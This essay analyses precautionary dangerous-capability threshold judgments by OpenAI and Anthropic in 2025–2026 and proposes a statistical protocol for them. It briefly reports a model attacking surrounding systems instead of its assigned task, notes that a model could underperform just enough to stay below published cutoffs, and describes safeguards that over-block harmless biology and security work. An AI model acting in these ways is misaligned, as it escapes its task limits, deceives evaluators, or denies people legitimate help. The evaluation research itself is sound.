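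Anthropic said it might remove these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Later evidence didn't settle the question. The laboratory trial of leading mid-2025 models with 153 novices made a large benefit unlikely but couldn't exclude a small one. In September 2026, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its current threshold for known weapons. It was treating much more capable models as having passed it.

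In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, yet claimed to have ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that any change needs the board's approval. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", and that the current policy didn't include them.

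Anthropic's answer is partly convincing. A company should be able to improve a policy it wrote with little experience, and Anthropic had recorded the change, although only in a marked-up document linked from its website. But applying ASL-3 as a precaution is enough only if the model doesn't need ASL-4, and without the promised evaluations, outsiders had less evidence for checking whether it did.

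### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Test results were mixed, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
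|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | No better than earlier models, but above the human average |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert (42%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the 80th percentile of experts (63%), but below their consensus answers (80%) |
| Ten hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

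The last result, from the outside research group SecureBio, could be due to chance, although it looks like a clear improvement. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, which was o3's average, would get at least four right about 5% of the time. OpenAI also asked seven experts to use the model for three to five hours each. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgment. Errors in its answers could cause even semi-experienced people to lose months of work.

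OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across the threshold even if none looked important by itself. This is a good argument when tests are small. On a test with 108 questions, such as ProtocolQA, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 7 points, so a developer that only compared each model with its predecessor could miss five successive 3-point gains that add up to 15 points.

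Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the same designation to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in almost identical words. The safeguards had become the default for OpenAI's leading models, and the company still described the designation as precautionary for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### The first High designation in cybersecurity

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, was very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. It treated the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High when it released the model on February 5, 2026.

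OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the results of three tests, each with its own cutoff. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for High capability but not sufficient, because none involved a hardened target with active defenders.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking contests, up to 12 attempts per challenge | Same as its predecessor | |
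| CVE-Bench: 34 flaws in web applications, average of 3 runs | 90% | 87% |
| Cyber Range: 15 simulated networks, at least one success in 16 attempts | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked "operational consistency", and CVE-Bench was the test of consistency. The two CVE-Bench scores correspond to 92 and 89 successes in 102 attempts. If that test decided the classification, a difference of three successes separated a High model from one below High. The 3-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 4 points if the attempts were independent.

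The Cyber Range results show a larger improvement, but this is also uncertain. GPT-5.3-Codex solved five scenarios that its predecessor had failed and failed one that its predecessor had solved. Two equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. Some of the new successes were still impressive. In one, without being told, the model detected that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, figured out how it worked and used it to break in.

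Irregular's outside tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have High capability. The model solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. On Irregular's three sets of shorter tasks, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well or better, though Irregular didn't use the same software for both models. So OpenAI was accurate when it said it could not be sure the model had High capability.

The safeguards combined trained refusals with a monitor that checks conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI also routed some high-risk requests to a less capable model and required people who often did sensitive security work to verify their identity.

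Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold soon mattered less, because later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and then Astra, solved most of Irregular's long scenarios at least once. A developer waiting for proof would have had little time to build safeguards before a much more capable model arrived. The later results don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex itself had reached the High threshold.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a verdict

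On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including during training. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

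On August 18, many tasks were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28. It also applied a version of the precautionary rule to individual alerts, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It cited its evidence "all together" and didn't say which result was decisive, but the definition of Critical limits which results could have been.

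- **The perfect score on ExploitBench** couldn't have settled the question. The test uses known flaws, while the definition requires a model to find unknown ones.
- **The new test with 20 recent flaws** made it less likely that Astra had seen the answers in training. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an attack.
- **The expert-led tests** on a browser and an operating system came closest to the definition.

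The expert-led tests probably resolved the doubt, because only they showed Astra doing the whole task against hardened targets, from finding unknown flaws to completing attacks. There were only two such targets. OpenAI paraphrased the definition more loosely in its announcement, changing "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". The new wording better describes tests that experts supervised.

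OpenAI already had the strictest controls in place for Astra during the 25 days between the two announcements. These controls mattered because testing was itself dangerous. When a model succeeds at such an evaluation, the developer is left with a working attack on widely used software.

For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on Astra's true rate.

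### A judgment held "with some uncertainty"

On the same day, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and decided not to designate the model as reaching CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it admitted some doubt. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

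Some results suggested that Mythos 5.1 might be close to the threshold. In one test, Anthropic gave it measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences and asked it to design better ones. It scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers in the US labor market on this kind of task. It also exceeded the score that Anthropic regards as notable on a second test, about viral shells. Anthropic says the abilities measured by these tests are necessary but not sufficient for designing a weapon.

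In another exercise, five biologists worked on protecting crops from an engineered disease, each paired with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. That could mean the model made up for missing expertise, which is close to what CB-2 describes. But five teams are too few to show much. Even a result in which both specialist teams outscored the other three would occur by chance one time in ten.

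Anthropic's argument that the model is below CB-2 relies mainly on experts who tried to plan attacks with it. The biologists gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, where 4 is the level of a world-leading expert. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Participants found that it rarely offered new ideas, accepted weak plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings in ways that only an expert would notice.

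These are good reasons, because a team that still needs an expert to catch the model's mistakes hasn't replaced the expert. However, the experts used an earlier version of the model without trained refusals, and some of the weaknesses may have been worse in that version. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. The panel also had only three chemists. One outside review agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2 but objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any third-party check of the judgment.

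Anthropic's doubt led it to add safeguards but not to designate the model CB-2. It restricted access to advanced biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, as it had for Mythos 5. These restrictions went further than those on its less capable models.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of AI progress, whether observed or expected. In the September system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed it. The company saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers. Ten weeks later, on November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, which companies file before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed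 from current models".

Anthropic made a forecast, which no test of its current models could confirm. In the "cannot rule out" decision about Astra, by contrast, OpenAI was uncertain about what an existing model could do and tested it further.

The measurements were close to the threshold well before November. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*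 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It used the company's index of scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

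Two further issues affect how this compares with the threshold:

- **How much of the speed-up AI caused.** METR guessed about 80%. If 80% of the increase above the old rate came from AI, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level, and the interval would become 1.4 to 2.4.
- **Which period to compare with.** METR used March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's period, the speed-up under Anthropic's definition would be larger.

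The interval includes 2 either way, so these figures can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Anthropic was less cautious in the September system card, where it said Mythos 5.1 was above the historical trend but in line with its models since Mythos Preview, and did not take this as a sign of further acceleration. But the threshold concerns a doubling of the older pace, so staying on a new, faster trend is not evidence that Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

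Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose the redactions. But it also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge which is best. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

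*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the forecast some support by highlighting METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. If the rate is already near 1.9 and rising, Anthropic can prepare for it to pass 2 without first settling whether it already has. Relying on the forecast also left open whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold in July, when the company was telling the public they hadn't.

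### The case for acting on doubt

The main advantage of adding safeguards when a capability can't be ruled out is that weak tests do less damage. Small or badly designed tests then mostly cause false alarms, which are usually much less harmful than missing a threshold crossing. Such misses are more likely if a developer needs proof of danger before adding safeguards.

Raising safeguards early also gives a developer time to build them and to learn from each release where they fail. Anthropic said applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. OpenAI began strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards in February and improved them with each launch, so it already had a system to build on when Astra arrived.

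### What the label hides

A precautionary designation is easy to mistake for a finding. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high'" in cybersecurity, although the system card made no such claim. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had "assessed" earlier models at High. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had assessed Astra's abilities as "critical", when OpenAI had only failed to rule this out. Anthropic also blurs the distinction in the Mythos 5.1 system card, judging in the summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning significant help with known weapons, but saying in the main text only that it "may cross" that threshold.

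In mid-2025, developers stopped being able to rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons. People who use the designations to track AI progress could take them to mean that models gained this ability then. If a later study finds that the models give novices little help, people may also conclude that the companies raised a false alarm, although the companies never claimed to have found the capability.

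Raising safeguards as a precaution can also weaken a developer's incentive to find out whether a model has the capability. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means a provisional designation can last indefinitely. Better evidence would still be useful because it could show that the safeguards are unnecessary or should be stronger.

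### Costs for legitimate users

Safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that the generally released Fable 5 redirects a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" to a weaker model. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 makes fewer of these errors than Fable 5 did at launch but still blocks some harmless security work out of caution.

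Stricter safeguards can also hinder work that improves safety. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some work by organizations trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI's monitors may also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Programs that give vetted users more access reduce the problem, but they favor people who can prove their identity and are willing to wait.

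### Similar doubts, different decisions

The decisions about GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on the developers' judgment. Both models passed tests that their developers considered necessary but not sufficient, and both had important weaknesses. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's long scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 lacked original ideas. OpenAI treated its model as having crossed the threshold, while Anthropic did not. Anthropic's decision is defensible because its evidence of weakness was more directly relevant to its threshold and it expanded its safeguards anyway. But neither company had published a rule that would have let an outsider predict both outcomes.

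Anthropic's own approach has also varied. In 2025, it treated a result just below its cutoff as a reason to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4, but in August 2026, it described an estimate just below a doubling of research progress as "not yet" a doubling. Mythos 5.1 also scored within the range for a higher level of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Those flaws may have inflated the score, but they don't show that the model is below the higher level.

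Competition makes it harder for developers to be consistent. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause development, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race ahead. Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behavior that might require such a pause.

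The argument about rivals is strongest against a long pause by one company. It is much weaker against restricting who can use a finished model or securing the systems used to test it, since a developer can do both and keep working. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that even a short pause need not weaken a company's position much. Despite the company's pauses, it released Astra less than a month after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

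## What would make a threshold judgment statistically sound?

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar doubts but made different decisions, and neither had published a rule that would have let outsiders predict its decision. A developer can write such a rule before it tests a model. The verdict is then less likely to depend on luck or on choices made after seeing the scores, though the test is no more like the real danger.

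### State the claim before testing

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case for AI into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them.

The claim that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon is too vague for a test score to support. A testable claim would be that, with tools attackers could get in the next six months, the model repairs fewer than half of a defined class of faulty laboratory procedures. This makes 50% the level of concern. The developer also has to argue that a model scoring below 50% wouldn't help a novice enough to matter.

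The developer then chooses its tolerable error rates. Suppose it accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 50%. It also wants at least an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 30%, so that the test doesn't flag nearly every model.

Established risk management also sets criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established frameworks.

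A claim can also change between models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from significant help to threat actors in general to only a model that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. It may be right that the new wording fits the threat better. When a definition changes, a developer can avoid suspicion by judging the next model under both versions and explaining any difference.

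### Choose the number of tasks and runs

A power calculation gives the number of tasks needed for these error rates. With 40 unrelated tasks, each attempted once, the developer could clear any model that solves 14 or fewer. It would wrongly clear a model with a true rate of 50% about 4% of the time and clear one with a true rate of 30% about 81% of the time. To also clear models with a true rate of 40%, the developer would need about 160 tasks.

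The same calculation works for existing tests. If OpenAI's level of concern on its 41-bug debugging test were 80%, the test could clear only models that fixed 27 bugs or fewer. A model would need a true fix rate of about 60% or less to have at least an 80% chance of being cleared. OpenAI could have worked this out before testing Astra, which fixed about 32 bugs.

The developer also has to account for correlation between related tasks. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each procedure. If scores on questions about the same procedure had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would give about as precise an estimate as 78 independent questions.

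To decide how many runs to make, the developer can test an earlier model several times and see how much of the variance comes from differences between runs.

### Fix the scoring rule

The developer should specify how many attempts the model gets, whether one success is enough, which tools it can use and how graders will score partial answers. It should also decide how to handle refusals, which can affect a result more than sampling error does.

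On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, Astra scored below the 80% cutoff when refusals counted as wrong and above it when they counted as correct. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out. Astra would have scored about 86% by that method, assuming it earned no credit on the questions it refused.

### Decide what an unclear result means

With 40 tasks and a level of concern of 50%, the developer could publish this rule in advance:

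| Tasks solved | Conclusion | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Below the level of concern | Current safeguards are enough |
| 15 to 25 | Unclear | Stronger safeguards apply while the developer gathers more evidence |
| 26 to 40 | Above the level of concern | Stronger safeguards apply |

Without the middle row, a developer under pressure to release can treat "we don't know" as "no".

The rule should also limit further testing. If an unclear result led to a second round of 40 new tasks with the same limits, the chance of eventually clearing a model with a true rate of 50% would rise from 4% to almost 8%. The developer can prevent this by splitting its 5% allowance between the two rounds, or by using a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

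A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold also needs an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers treat results as valid for a limited time, because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after release.

When testing ends, the developer should publish the number of tasks, runs and successes, a confidence interval, and any departures from the plan. Publishing results for each task is even better, because others can then compare models properly and check how related tasks affect the interval.

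### Getting more from few tasks

Several statistical methods can extract more information from the same tests. Each one does so by adding assumptions.

**Paired comparison.** The developer gives a new model and an earlier one the same tasks. If the new model alone solves b of the n tasks and the earlier model alone solves c, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

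Suppose the earlier model solves 50 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 60. If the models took separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from −4 to 24 percentage points. If they took the same tasks, and the new model solved 13 that the earlier model missed but missed three that the earlier model solved, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points. Matching that precision with separate sets would require more than three times as many tasks per model.

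Comparing a new model with an earlier one assumes that both had the same tools, time and scoring. The comparison also measures only the improvement, so it can show that the new model is below a threshold only if the earlier one was safely below it. Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison when it judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below its threshold for novel weapons. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Any doubt about whether Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold therefore also applies to Opus 5.5.

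A developer can make comparisons between new and old models safer by deciding in advance how large an improvement would matter. It should also keep comparing new models with the same old one, so that small gains don't add up unnoticed.

**Multilevel models.** These pool related tests by pulling each test's score toward the average of the group. The estimate for one test is

w × its own score + (1 − w) × the group average, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

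σ is the standard error of the test's score, and τ is how much true rates vary between tests. Suppose a model averages 40% on a group of cybersecurity tests but scores 60% on one test of 20 tasks, so σ is about 11 points. If τ is 10 points, the weight on that test's own score, w, is about 0.45, and the pooled estimate for the test is 49%. The standard error falls to about 7 points, ignoring uncertainty in τ and the group average.

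Pooling adds the assumption that the developer had no reason to expect this test to differ from the others, which can be dangerous in a safety assessment. With a cutoff of 50%, pooling would have moved a worrying score of 60% to just below the cutoff, although the model might be unusually good at that one kind of attack. Having only a few tests also gives a poor estimate of τ. Pooling is therefore better suited to estimating general ability than to ruling out one specific capability, and a developer that uses it should also report the unpooled scores.

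**Item response models.** Educational testers use these to allow for the difficulty of each question. In the common version that Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with difficulty set by the logarithm of the time a task takes people.

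If a is 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of solving a task of difficulty 2. The information a task gives about ability is a² times p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. That is 0.25 for the easier task and 0.105 for the harder one, so 20 of the easier tasks give about as much information as 48 of the harder ones. For a threshold judgment, the most useful tasks are those that a model right at the threshold would solve about half the time.

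To use this method, the developer has to estimate the difficulty of every task from the results of many models or people, but few have taken the newest dangerous-capability tests. The usual version also assumes that a single ability explains the results and that the remaining errors are random.

Jo and Wilson argue that AI models systematically violate the assumption of random errors. A change in wording, sampling settings or surrounding context can shift a model's performance in a consistent direction. Most tests include only one wording of each question, so adding more questions in the same style might not average out this effect. The choice of method can also change a comparison, because two models with the same percentage correct can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions. A plain average assumes that every question is equally informative. Jo and Wilson propose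 an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators document and justify their choice of method, and they don't recommend one method for all cases.

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) reviewed a broader set of statistical methods for AI, including some for evaluation, and found that most were still in the research phase. Paired comparison is the easiest of the three methods discussed here to adopt now, because developers already run many of the same tests on successive models.

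### What is binding and what is advice

The law requires very little of this protocol. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't specify how many tasks or runs to use, or what confidence level to meet.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define in advance what risk they will accept and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that tests failed to draw out a model's full ability. Signatories also commit to scientifically rigorous evaluations, which the chapter links to adequate sample sizes and statistical power. Anthropic documents how it meets its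 obligations under the Code and California's frontier AI law in a separate compliance framework.

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is advisory. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. A companion report on statistical models, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A threshold judgment usually depends on the expected accuracy across that wider population.

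The Frontier Model Forum, drawing mainly on the practices of its member companies, recommends repeated runs with varied prompts, and adequate samples and control groups for trials with people. It is more tentative about reporting uncertainty, writing that results "may include error margins or confidence intervals". It also says developers may set in advance the size of improvement that triggers a deeper assessment, and may prefer to assess too many models rather than too few.

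STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations published in 2025 by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, resembles a checklist. Developers who follow it report the number of test items, the number of runs, confidence bounds and details of any human baseline. They also explain what results would have shown that the capability was present or absent. Developers leave out this explanation more often than any other part of the protocol.

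### How recent system cards compare

The table compares four judgments from three system cards with the protocol. Its results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are those quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Judgment | Number of tasks or people | Runs | Uncertainty | Cutoff | Rule for reaching a verdict |
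|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, known biological threats (September) | Four tests of 60 to 322 questions | Not stated in the text | No intervals in the text | Stated for all four tests | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, AI self-improvement (September) | Five tests, including 41 bugs | Not stated in the text for the 41 bugs | No interval in the text | Mentioned for the 41 bugs, but without a number | Not stated |
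| Claude Mythos 5.1, novel weapons (September) | Panels that included three chemists, and an exercise with five biologists | Exercises with people | Too few people for a useful interval | Notable scores for some automated tests | Expert judgment, held "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, novel weapons (November) | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | Exercises with people | Counts allow readers to calculate some intervals | No triggering score, according to Mowshowitz | Expert judgment |

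OpenAI does the best job of stating its cutoffs. Its Astra card also includes some measures of uncertainty, such as 95% confidence intervals for its tests of fixed jailbreak prompts, but the text gives none for the scores that bear most directly on the thresholds.

On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, Astra scored 45.37% with refusals counted as correct, below the cutoff of 54%. If Astra answered each of the 108 questions once, the 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 55%, which includes the cutoff. Its unadjusted score of 41.36% is consistent with three runs per question. If half the variance came from differences between runs, averaging three would narrow the interval to about 38% to 53%, which excludes the cutoff. Readers can't tell whether Astra was clearly below the cutoff without knowing how many runs there were and how consistent the answers were. Astra received its High designation anyway, so the missing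 information did no harm in this case.

The Mythos 5.2 judgment mainly lacks a decision rule. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. If Anthropic had said in advance that a feasibility score of 5 would count as a crossing, a top score of 3 would be much easier to interpret.

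The number of participants can also overstate the amount of evidence. Thirteen of the 16 people in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, which gives a Wilson interval of 57% to 93%. But participants worked in teams, and teammates' answers are probably related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Objections

Hard tasks are too expensive to build in large numbers, so some tests will always be too small to clear a model that is close to a threshold. The protocol doesn't require a developer with 20 difficult tasks to build 160, but it does stop the developer from drawing a conclusion that would need 160. The developer can accept an unclear result and add safeguards. It can also save money by building tasks near the threshold's difficulty, and by running a small part of a test before deciding whether the model is close enough to need the rest, as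 the Frontier Model Forum suggests. The choice to stop early has to be part of the plan, or it will change the error rates.

*Release schedules leave too little time.* METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of how easily Astra's behavior can be monitored when it works as an agent, and OpenAI reports that limited time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis. But evaluators can finish most of the protocol before the new model exists, including the claim, the tasks, the human baselines, the earlier model's results and the decision rule. Developers can also test versions from earlier in training, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that methods for predicting how the final model will differ aren't yet reliable. If time runs out, the result is unclear, and the decision rule already specifies what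 happens in that case.

Setting the claim and the error rates can be worth the work even though tests wear out quickly, because both can outlast any one set of tasks. In the Astra card alone, OpenAI retired three cybersecurity tests and two biology tests, and said it might retire two more. A developer can replace tasks gradually and give several models both the old and new ones to see whether the new set is harder. Once even weak models pass a test, a high score reveals little, but an unexpectedly low one could still reveal a broken setup or a model that isn't trying.

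Developers can publish the number of questions, the number of runs and the width of an interval without helping anyone make a weapon. There is good reason to keep biological questions and attack methods secret, since publishing them could help attackers or spoil the test. Publishing cutoffs also carries some risk, because a later model could learn them in training and underperform just enough to stay below them. OpenAI already publishes most of its biology cutoffs without publishing the questions, and it has shared its confidential threat scenarios with trusted outsiders. A developer that considers its decision rule sensitive could give a dated copy to a regulator or auditor before testing and publish it later.

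The most serious objection is that precise statistics on a poor proxy can mislead, because a narrow interval can make weak evidence look scientific. Suppose sampling error adds an uncertainty of 10 points to a score, and doubts about how the test relates to real attacks add another 20. If the two are independent, the total is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 points. Four times as many tasks would halve the sampling error but reduce the total only to about 21. The developer should spend the money for those extra tasks on a laboratory trial or a more realistic test.

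Even a rough estimate of sampling error helps researchers interpret conflicting results. If a model does well on a written test but its users do badly in the laboratory, researchers need to know the uncertainty in both results before they can tell whether the written test was a poor proxy for laboratory performance or one of the studies was too small.
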